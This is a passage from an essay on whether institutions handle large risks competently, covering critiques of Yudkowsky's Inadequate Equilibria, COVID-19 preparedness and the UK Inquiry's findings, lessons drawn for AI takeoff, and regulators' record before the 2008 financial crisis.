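His other main example is Japanese monetary policy. Some years before the book, he remarked in a paper that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since he was not an economist and Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing population. Yudkowsky replied that he had read several economics bloggers and worked out which of them to trust.

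Yudkowsky thought that a mistake costing trillions of dollars could easily persist at the Bank of Japan. Only the bank controlled the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the error couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it, and trading shares would not have changed the policy. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale under pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3%, after a trend of falling output, and concluded that a lack of money had been holding the economy far below its capacity.

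Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared Yudkowsky's account of Japan's economy with official figures and found that it was wrong. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. The Bank of Japan did not achieve sustained inflation at its 2% target until at least 2022. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had used the episode to show that he could know better than experts, but had got the basic facts wrong. He did not conclude that creating money had been a mistake.

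Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky had trusted, thought the policy had raised output for a time but found "trillions of dollars" excessive. He pointed out that Japan's working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, so output might have done worse without the policy. Other economists also disagreed about how badly Japan had been doing. Reichlin (2015), in *Commentary*, blamed the country's long deflation partly on the bank's delay and its mismanagement of expectations. Paul Krugman, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, noted that output per working-age adult had grown faster in Japan than in the United States since around 2000. The bank was probably too cautious, but the evidence doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that it made an enormous, easily corrected blunder.

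Governors who gain nothing from a better policy have no special reason to adopt or resist one, so the explanation also doesn't account for why these governors held out against their own government. A commenter on the chapter asked why they didn't give in, and others suggested that they sincerely disliked inflation or feared losses on the bank's own holdings. Either suggestion may be right, but neither follows from the absence of a bonus.

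### Should outsiders trust themselves?

The friend told Yudkowsky that he rejected epistemic modesty, the view that people should be slow to think they know better than everyone else, though his question might suggest it. A 2017 review of Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* on the Bayesian Investor blog treats the whole book as an attack on modesty. Yudkowsky quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who recommended following the majority on most questions and departing from it only for very good reasons. Gregory Lewis published a longer defence of modesty in autumn 2017. He argued that people should give little weight to the view they find most persuasive, and should generally adopt what an idealised consensus of experts would hold. He allowed that they can still say how a question looks to them, so long as they keep this separate from what they believe after taking everyone else's judgement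 into account.

The case for modesty is that when two people disagree and each thinks the other is reasoning badly, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is right. Yudkowsky's answer is to look at incentives. He would readily defer to the stock market, but not to a committee whose members lose nothing by being wrong. Aaronson, a computer scientist, made a similar distinction in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A blogger might be right about the Bank of Japan, because insiders who agreed would find it hard to act, but the same blogger is unlikely to be right that IBM's shares are mispriced. Aaronson accepted that the blogger had been right about Japan more than five years before Barnett checked the figures, which rather supports Lewis. Poor incentives at an institution are a reason to listen to its critics, but they don't make an outsider any better at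 judging which critic is correct.

Modesty, in the sense of deferring to experts, is less reassuring about AI than it may appear, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and many eminent ones are worried. Someone can also defer to them completely and still doubt that governments will do what they recommend. Expecting competent people to handle the danger requires trusting institutions as well as experts, and neither Finney nor Lewis offers much reason to trust institutions.

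### Groups that govern themselves

People who have solved such problems raise a different objection. *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* argues that Yudkowsky explains bad equilibria very well but offers no way out of them beyond noticing the failure and looking after yourself. Parents who learn about fish oil can try to get it for their own child. Yudkowsky himself hung about 130 light bulbs in his home to treat his wife's winter depression after the standard therapy lamp had failed, and she improved. But individuals can't protect themselves this way from a catastrophe that affects everyone.

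The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying people who shared a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system. Her paper *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) sets out the assumptions behind standard policy on such resources, the first being that users care only about immediate gains and will not cooperate. Writers on bad equilibria often assume much the same. In one of the best-known scenarios, from an essay by Scott Alexander that Zvi summarises in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, fishermen would all benefit from using filters but can't punish those who refuse.

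Ostrom found real fishermen who had solved this kind of problem. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred of them had been fighting over the best places to fish. Over roughly a decade they agreed on a list of sites, drew lots for starting positions each September, and moved along by one site a day so everybody had a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took little effort, because a man who found somebody else's boat at his site had good reason to complain. Ostrom also recorded failures, including fisheries elsewhere in Turkey. Groups tended to succeed when they knew who belonged, could watch one another, had a say in the rules, and punished first offences lightly.

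The game between the two companies shows why this can work. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other is fast, then is fast in every later round. A company that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that, instead of 4 every time. If the chance of another round is at least one third, cheating doesn't raise a company's expected total. The loss of future cooperation is enough to deter cheating, so no government has to impose a fine.

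The leading AI companies resemble Ostrom's fishermen in that they are few and know one another well. But a boat is much easier to see than a training run in somebody else's data centre, and newcomers can enter the industry from any country with enough money and chips. The calculation also depends on there being another round. A company that expects the first superintelligence to settle the competition for good has little future cooperation to lose. Ostrom's evidence refutes the idea that groups never escape these traps without a central authority, but it gives less hope for a competition that may have a last round.

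### What would a surviving world look like?

Yudkowsky had applied his theory to AI from the start. Before 2015 almost nobody in universities worked on alignment. Someone who trusted academia to take every good opportunity would have inferred that there was nothing useful to do, but Yudkowsky thought the field's incentives explained the neglect just as well. In 2017 he added that AI researchers often told him privately that they were worried but didn't dare say so in public.

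In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he went much further and argued that the world does not look like one that will survive. In a surviving world, he wrote, people would have started decades earlier and would have a written plan that held up under criticism. Half of the talented people who now go into string theory would work on alignment. Researchers would look for flaws in their own proposals without waiting for others to find them, and someone who pointed out a deadly problem would get a solution or a good reason not to worry, instead of a shrug.

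This argument judges the danger by how the world looks, but the absence of a plan is strong evidence of doom only if worlds without plans usually perish. If companies can make AI safe by correcting ordinary faults as they appear, as Narayanan and Kapoor broadly expect, many surviving worlds would look as disorganised as ours. Nobody has seen another world, so Yudkowsky's picture of a surviving one comes from his own view of how hard alignment is. The comparison will alarm people who share that view but gives others no new reason to adopt it, although they might still ask why so little has been written down about how to survive a technology that its own makers call dangerous.

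### Prediction or hindsight?

In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warned that people could abuse his theory. Careless reasoners will "detect inadequacy every time [they] go looking for it", he wrote, and dismiss physicists on the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken. Every institution has some bad incentives, so anyone can invent a story that blames them for a failure.

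Parts of the theory make predictions. The boom town should have many overpriced houses and few bargains, which someone could check by counting them. Yudkowsky also argued that when people keep quiet because everyone else does, the silence should break suddenly once somebody speaks out and gets away with it. He had described this happening with gay marriage and, in 2014, with public talk of AI risk. He credited the 2014 change more to a careless tweet by Elon Musk than to a sober essay by Stephen Hawking. In 2023, after years in which few eminent researchers had spoken out, hundreds signed the statement on extinction within weeks. This roughly fits his prediction, though he could not have given the year.

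He predicted much less about the competence of any particular institution. He wrote that it would be no surprise if the Bank of Japan were competent, and not much of a surprise if it were incompetent. Because his theory allows for both, neither outcome would support it much. But the theory can still give people who assumed the bank must be right a reason to look at what it did.

The dialogue about the babies includes a better test. The economist points out that European countries had approved fish oil. Another character replies that their politics are no wiser overall, and asks what the theory predicts if every system is bad. The economist answers that different systems are bad in different ways. This is true, but it explains the result only after the fact. European scientists competed for the same journals as American ones, so those incentives can't explain why only the American babies went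 without fish oil. A proper test would rate many institutions on their incentives before anyone knew how they had performed, including the ones that turned out to do well. Yudkowsky chose his two main examples because he already believed they were failures, and he was at least partly wrong about one of them.

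## How did institutions handle pandemics?

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, but did not rate their institutions' incentives. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Within three months, doctors in Wuhan were treating patients for an unfamiliar pneumonia, later named COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that by the end of 2021, 14.9 million more people had died than would have died in normal times. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom handled the pandemic well.

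### A danger everyone knew about

Institutions had noticed the general danger. SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and a related disease, MERS, appeared in 2012. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The British government had a pandemic strategy, and in 2016 its officials had rehearsed their response to a MERS outbreak.

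In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Heather Hallett, the former judge in charge, concluded that Britain had long planned for an influenza pandemic, and that these preparations were inadequate for the kind of pandemic that struck. To contain a new virus, a country has to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected, and expand this work very quickly. Britain had no system that could do this. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had ever properly tested it. When covid arrived, ministers neither applied nor adapted it. Independent Nurse's *Government failed the public with fatal strategic flaws in pandemic plans* noted that planners had concentrated on influenza despite the earlier coronavirus outbreaks in Asia.

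UK ministers failed to see how far the virus had spread. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, which accompanied its November 2025 report, the country did too little testing to reveal the spread. The health department gave misleading assurances, and the widespread view that Britain was well prepared made matters worse. The expectation that competent people were handling the problem therefore did some of the damage, and some of the people responsible for handling it shared that expectation.

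### Did the scores predict deaths?

Most early tests of the Global Health Security Index found that it had failed to predict how countries would fare in the pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared countries' scores with their deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reviewed the published tests, some of which had found more deaths in countries with higher scores. The results also depended on when researchers stopped counting deaths. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) looked at the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher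 scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

Part of the puzzle comes from the data. Countries that test widely count more of their dead, and rich countries have more old people, whom covid was far more likely to kill. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), countries with higher scores on the preparedness index had reported slightly more deaths 300 days after their first case. Once the researchers corrected for missing data and adjusted for age, each 10% increase in score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, with an uncertainty range from no difference to about 20% fewer. One of the researchers was also affiliated with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped produce the index.

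*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) made similar corrections but reached a less favorable result. It estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted them for conditions such as age, altitude and national income, and compared the results with twelve measures of preparedness, including the index and its components. None of the measures was meaningfully linked to how many people caught the virus or what share of them died.

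Trust was a better predictor of infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 13%. It is far from certain that the link is causal, since trusting countries differ from others in many ways and most of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Still, having excellent laboratories doesn't ensure that people will follow a government's advice.

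*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. It uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the pre-pandemic trend, in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, which avoids relying on each country's own count of covid deaths. Across all 59 countries, higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. However, the study used the 2021 edition of the index, so it does not test a forecast made before the pandemic.

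The scores probably captured the general advantages of being a rich country, which helped somewhat, but they were little use for predicting which of two rich countries would cope. The publishers had warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, so it was a mistake to treat first place as evidence that a country was prepared enough.

### A week in March

At the request of WHO's member states, an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf reviewed the early response to Covid-19. In May 2021 the panel concluded that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did, and that many governments wasted February waiting to see what would happen. The British inquiry reached the same verdict on its own government and, according to Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, also called February a "lost month".

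The Inquiry summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". By 13 March it was clear that case numbers were several times higher than officials had estimated, and that the plan to slow the spread could leave hospitals overwhelmed. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry accepted that the lockdown was necessary by then, but thought earlier restrictions might have shortened it or made it unnecessary.

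The Inquiry's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. The estimate came from a model by Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London. Infections were doubling every few days, so a week made a large difference in the model. But the Inquiry described the result badly. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, wrote on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that the summary should not have said that modelling had "established" the figure, because all models rest on assumptions and the public might take the number for a fact.

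He also asked Ferguson what the model had compared. In its hypothetical scenario, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier, but the summary had credited the whole benefit to the lockdown. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definite and pointed out that the main report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He denied that either criticism changed the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

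Other critics went further. Professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled history (Johnston 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Before the report came out, Simmons had argued in The Spectator that cases peaked before the lockdown because people were already taking precautions, and that Sweden's first wave followed a similar path to Britain's.

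If Simmons is right, the legal order achieved less than the Inquiry thinks, but that doesn't mean the government was right to wait. People took precautions because they were alarmed, and ministers could have given them clear reasons for alarm sooner. The corrected description of the model is consistent with this, because the model moves both the advice and the order earlier. Even if the figure of 23,000 is far too high, a week's delay would still have been a serious mistake.

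By the autumn, ministers no longer had the excuse, available in March, that they had never faced anything like this. The Inquiry found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. When the more transmissible Alpha variant arrived, all four governments again waited until infections were critical, although the Inquiry considered the variant's emergence entirely foreseeable.

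### Vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence for expecting institutions to cope. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

American money did much to speed up Covid vaccines. A drug company normally finishes one trial before it pays for the next, and it doesn't build production lines for a vaccine that may not work. This makes sense for the company, but in a pandemic a month's delay does far more harm than wasting money on an unused factory. From May 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed paid for several vaccines at once, and for their manufacture while trials were still running. It also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so companies would lose little if a vaccine failed. The programme's goal was 300 million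 doses by January 2021. It had about 64 million by the end of that month, which was still extraordinarily fast.

This was the kind of problem Yudkowsky describes, in which everybody would gain from a change that no company could afford to make alone. A government with enough money solved it within months. It was helped by years of research on SARS and MERS, which had already shown which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should target. Money and urgency alone don't guarantee a vaccine, since HIV still has none after four decades of trying.

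Estimates of how many lives the Covid vaccines saved depend heavily on the method. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines saved 19.8 million lives in the first year of vaccination, or 14.4 million when they used only officially reported deaths. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million by the end of 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million.

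Watson's team used a model of how the virus spreads, so their estimate includes people who survived because vaccination kept others from infecting them. Ioannidis's team made a simpler calculation from the number of people vaccinated in each age group, their risk of dying if infected, and how much the vaccine reduced that risk. They assumed a lower risk of death and weaker protection, and largely left out the benefit to other people. That probably makes their figure too low. Watson's is probably too high, because the model assumed people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many would have stayed at home as the hospitals filled. The true number is probably between the two, and even the lower estimate means that vaccines saved a great many lives.

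Governments distributed the vaccines much less well than scientists developed them. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) quotes WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that too many countries had to wait while others got far more than they needed. By the time the Delta variant appeared in 2021, Britain's governments had learned enough to delay reopening while more people got vaccinated. But the Inquiry judged that their approach later that year would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well, or if the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones.

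### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

Countries have tried to write some of these lessons into a legally binding treaty. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted what WHO calls the world's first Pandemic Agreement. To get it adopted, governments left the hardest question, how to share dangerous viruses and the medicines developed from them, to a later annex. No country can sign the treaty until the assembly adopts that annex.

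Under the treaty, participating drug companies would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they were producing for a pandemic. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) explains that WHO would distribute them according to risk and need. In return, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous viruses and their genetic data. But a country has little left to bargain with once it has handed over a sample. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reported that the African Group wants states or regions to keep control of their samples and data. Manufacturers would get access only by signing contracts, including one to share the benefits. Indonesia, speaking for another group of countries, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

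Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. After missing that deadline, they met again in Geneva for two weeks, ending on 13 November without a final text. A few weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a declaration calling on them to finish. Meanwhile, Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and hantavirus had broken out earlier in the year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives the new target as May 2027.

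The United States will probably not be part of any of this. It says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). It has also rejected the 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. The US paid for much of the fastest vaccine programme in history, but it is now cutting back on the technology behind it. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

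International funding for pandemic preparedness also falls short. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics required about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help fill the gap, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, over about two years. That is less than a twentieth of the roughly $21 billion the estimate implies for that period, although countries also spend their own money.

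Britain has kept more of what it learned. Hallett's first report recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held a large one in autumn 2025. She also wanted a single independent body responsible for preparedness, and outside experts to challenge official thinking. The government published a formal response to her second report in March (UK Government, 2026). Britain has not yet had to sustain this work through a long quiet period or a tight budget, which is when earlier preparations broke down.

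### What covid suggested to people worried about AI

Early in the covid pandemic, when the outcome was still unclear, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used it to question the comfort people often take in the prospect of a slow AI takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world gradually enough for people to adapt. Christiano defines it as world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This would give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) argued that covid had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them.

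Her first example was SARS. Governments learned from it, but the lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. She suggested that the most advanced AI might likewise differ from earlier systems in just the ways that matter. Britain's response to covid supports her argument, but South Korea's does not. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It was testing widely within weeks of its first covid case and had very few deaths in 2020. This shows that institutions can apply an old lesson to a new disease, but South Korea had already suffered a coronavirus outbreak at home, while Britain had mostly observed outbreaks abroad.

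Krakovna pointed out that Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, yet most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. These were cheap precautions against a danger that experts had described for years. A later comment under her essay was a little more hopeful, because governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. The Inquiry's account of Delta supports this. But the improvement came after governments had faced nearly the same problem several times, and Alpha had caught them unprepared only months before Delta.

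The comment also called covid a warning about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, because the pandemic may have begun in a laboratory. It said there was no sign that anyone had acted on the warning. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, the American president ordered restrictions on funding for such research. Scientists were still arguing then about where the virus had come from.

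Krakovna's third point was about consensus. As late as March 2020, people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, and those who wanted to act early seemed to be panicking. She expected the same with AI, where people who play down the danger can seem prudent. Her point describes early 2020 well, but she wrote her essay months before the vaccines arrived. Governments that had ignored cheap precautions proved good at funding an expensive remedy quickly, at least when scientists already had a fair idea of how to make one.

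In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Sammy Martin (2020) agreed that preparation had been poor, but was more struck by how strongly people had reacted, and observed that pessimists had also been wrong. On 1 March 2020, Wei Dai had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. British behavioural scientists had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough for it to work, but compliance was higher than they expected. Hanson had doubted that most governments could suppress the virus by copying only parts of China's approach, but Germany and New Zealand did so within two months.

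Martin called this the *Morituri Nolumus Mori* effect, a joke from a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". Governments and individuals react to immediate danger more forcefully than pessimists expect, but they plan no better than pessimists expect, and their effort fades once the danger seems less immediate. The effect resembles Schubert's sleepwalk bias, as the two men noted in the comments.

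He also thought it explained an odd pattern. Each infected person at first passed the virus to three or four others, but in the United States that number fell to about one and stayed there for months. Martin took up the idea that people were acting like a thermostat. When cases rose they stayed at home, and when cases fell they went out again, so the epidemic neither grew out of control nor ended. Governments that planned ahead could do better. European lockdowns brought the number down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's brought it down to about 0.4.

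Later events fit this theory fairly well. The worst forecasts never came true, and governments did ease off once the danger seemed to recede, then reacted late in the autumn. The stalled treaty also fits, since the effect gives nobody a reason to prepare between pandemics. But the reaction still left deaths at a terrible level, with covid killing more than 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021. Martin noted that skilled forecasters consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths worldwide. The roughly 7 million deaths that countries have officially reported are below that figure, but WHO's estimate of excess deaths is above it.

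A commenter on his essay reasonably objected that staying at home protects the person who does it, so it required no public spirit, and other dangers might not work that way. Governments, too, later reacted most strongly where doing so protected them directly. Rich countries quickly bought vaccines for their own people but were slow to share them, even though they had good reasons to want the virus under control everywhere.

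Martin imagined AI following a similar course, with years of small warnings and ignored experts, then a sudden panic and bans on development "right before the crisis hits", or possibly just after it is too late. He was unsure whether people would react as strongly to a danger they had no instincts about. The effect of a late reaction also depends on how fast the danger grows. He thought the measures of March 2020 would have stopped the virus completely if each infected person had initially passed it to only one or two others, but would have been clearly inadequate if the number had been eight.

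## How did institutions handle financial crises?

Institutions should have had an unusually good chance of noticing the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 in time. Unlike Covid, which reached most countries from outside, it grew inside banks that governments licensed and inspected, in an industry where thousands of people are well paid to make forecasts.

The 2008 financial crisis began with American mortgages. Lenders gave home loans to people with poor credit histories (subprime loans), and banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. Many buyers used money borrowed for only days or weeks. When house prices fell, more homeowners defaulted. Nobody could tell which banks would bear the losses, so lenders became afraid to lend to any of them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009, as International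 Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Ahir and Loungani noted in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*.

### People who saw it coming

In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed). Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's head of research, warned there in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) that the people who managed other people's money had reasons to take hidden risks.

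A fund manager can beat rivals for years by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong, such as selling insurance against a disaster. The profits look like the result of skill until the disaster happens. Managers also feel safe copying one another, since they are unlikely to be fired for losses that everyone else shares. Rajan concluded that financial firms could expose themselves to unlikely risks that "their own collective behavior makes more likely". He thought banks might stop lending to one another, which happened two years later.

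Rajan's audience was not persuaded. In a commentary on his paper, Kohn (2005), a Fed governor, set out Greenspan's view that the new financial instruments helped borrowers and lenders divide up risk in ways that suited them. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise largely misguided.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had given similar warnings since 2003. Claudio Borio and William White argued that credit and asset prices could grow dangerously even while inflation was low. In the bank's annual report of June 2007, its staff pointed out that virtually no one had foreseen the Great Depression of the 1930s. That March, Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, had told Congress that the damage from subprime loans "seems likely to be contained".

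This view was understandable, because the fall in American share prices after 2000 had wiped out several times the value of all subprime loans, yet led to only a mild recession. But banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage securities, so losses that the economy could easily have absorbed were enough to ruin them.

The IMF, Rajan's own employer, did no better than the Fed. Its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed its record in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011), in which Tax Research UK reproduced a press account of the review, quotes the main findings. As late as the summer of 2008, the IMF's managers were confident that "the US has avoided a hard landing". The evaluators blamed groupthink, intellectual capture, and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely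 to have a major financial crisis. According to VoxEU's summary of the same findings, the IMF's views on the United States paralleled the Fed's, even when there were obvious tensions in the housing market. The IMF seems to have assumed that the Fed had the problem under control.

In November 2008 the Queen visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, summarised a British Academy forum's answer. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, though nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. People in finance had often done their own jobs well by the usual measures, but had not seen how this added up to imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". They called this a failure of "the collective imagination of many bright people".

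In *Letter to the Queen*, Hodgson and other economists thought this let their profession off too lightly. They complained that economists' training had come to value mathematical technique above knowledge of how economies work. In a follow-up letter, Besley and Hennessy quoted a description of plainer failures by the British authorities. The financial regulator had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business, the Bank of England had cut back its work on financial stability, and the Treasury, which was responsible for bringing everything together, had also missed the risks.

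### How often do forecasters foresee a recession?

Rajan did not say when a crisis would come, and forecasters who do give dates have a poor record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of the 153 recessions in that period, the consensus of private-sector economists in April of the year before had predicted only five, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). Forecasters usually knew that a recession year would be different from other years, but they underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. An and colleagues found that official forecasts were virtually the same as private ones.

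Some of these missed recessions are less damning than they sound, because a published forecast can be an average of possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that the economy will grow by 3% and a 30% chance that it will shrink by 2%. The average is growth of 1.5%, so the published forecast shows no recession. But averaging cannot explain why forecasters were still so far off late in the recession year itself, when they already had plenty of evidence of the recession.

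Not everyone who predicted trouble before 2008 showed foresight, since some people predict a crash every year and will eventually be right. Rajan deserves more credit because he described how a crisis would work. Regulators could also have acted on his warning by making banks borrow less, even without knowing when house prices would fall.

### Could anyone have prevented it?

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. In January 2011 the commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, reckless borrowing by households and Wall Street, and badly prepared policy makers. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) quotes the commission's finding that leading financiers and public officials had "ignored warnings". The Fed had been able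 to set standards for risky mortgages since 1994, but it did not tighten them properly until 2008.

The insurer AIG had done almost exactly what Rajan described. It sold $79 billion of insurance on mortgage securities, according to CNN Money's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011), and could not pay when its customers needed the money. Any firm that stayed out of the boom risked losing business to rivals, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the Fed had no competitors and could have changed the rules for every firm. The commission, quoted by Courthouse News, thought regulators had too often lacked the "political will" to challenge the firms they oversaw.

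All six Democrats on the commission supported the report, according to HousingWire, and all four Republicans dissented. Peter Wallison wrote his own dissent, blaming the government's efforts to increase home ownership. Like the majority's account, his implies that the crisis was avoidable, since a better government policy could have prevented it.

In their joint dissent, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas argued that the majority had listed everything that went wrong without working out what had caused the crisis. They reduced the list to ten essential causes. They also suggested that stricter American regulation might not have prevented a crisis that struck so many countries.

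Countries under the same global pressures fared very differently. Canada's government bought mortgages from its banks to keep them lending, but no Canadian bank failed, which suggests that national rules made some difference. It is less clear what the Fed could realistically have done in 2005. It would have had to make mortgages harder to get during a popular boom, because of a warning that most eminent economists rejected. If it had succeeded, there would have been no crisis to prove that it was right. The crisis was probably avoidable in the sense that officials had the legal power to prevent much of it, but they had little to gain by using that power.

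### The rescue

Once the danger was obvious, governments acted quickly. The day after Lehman failed, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue for the banks on 29 September, but share prices plunged and Congress passed a revised version four days later. The Treasury used much of the money to buy shares in banks, which let them absorb larger losses.

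Many European banks had borrowed dollars to buy American securities, and when lenders refused to renew those loans, the banks' own central banks could not create dollars to replace them. The Fed solved this with swap lines. It gave a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for the same value of its own currency, and the two agreed to reverse the exchange later at the original rate. The foreign central bank then lent the dollars to its banks and bore the loss if they failed to repay. Fourteen central banks had swap lines with the Fed. The amount they owed reached about $580 billion in December 2008, and they repaid all of it.

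Governments also spent money to replace some of the spending that households and firms had cut. China announced a 4 trillion yuan programme in November 2008, and the United States passed a $787 billion programme the following February.

In *The System Worked*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2014) argues that institutions handled the 2008 financial crisis successfully. He had been among the pessimists in 2008, according to Boston Review, and set out to explain why he had been wrong. He compares the crisis with the Great Depression. Share and house prices worldwide fell further in the first ten months of the 2008 crisis than at the start of the Depression, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which published an earlier version of his argument. After 1929, governments raised tariffs against one another and let thousands of banks fail, and world industrial output fell for about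 three years. In the 2008 crisis, governments mostly avoided a trade war and kept their largest banks from failing, and output began to recover after about a year.

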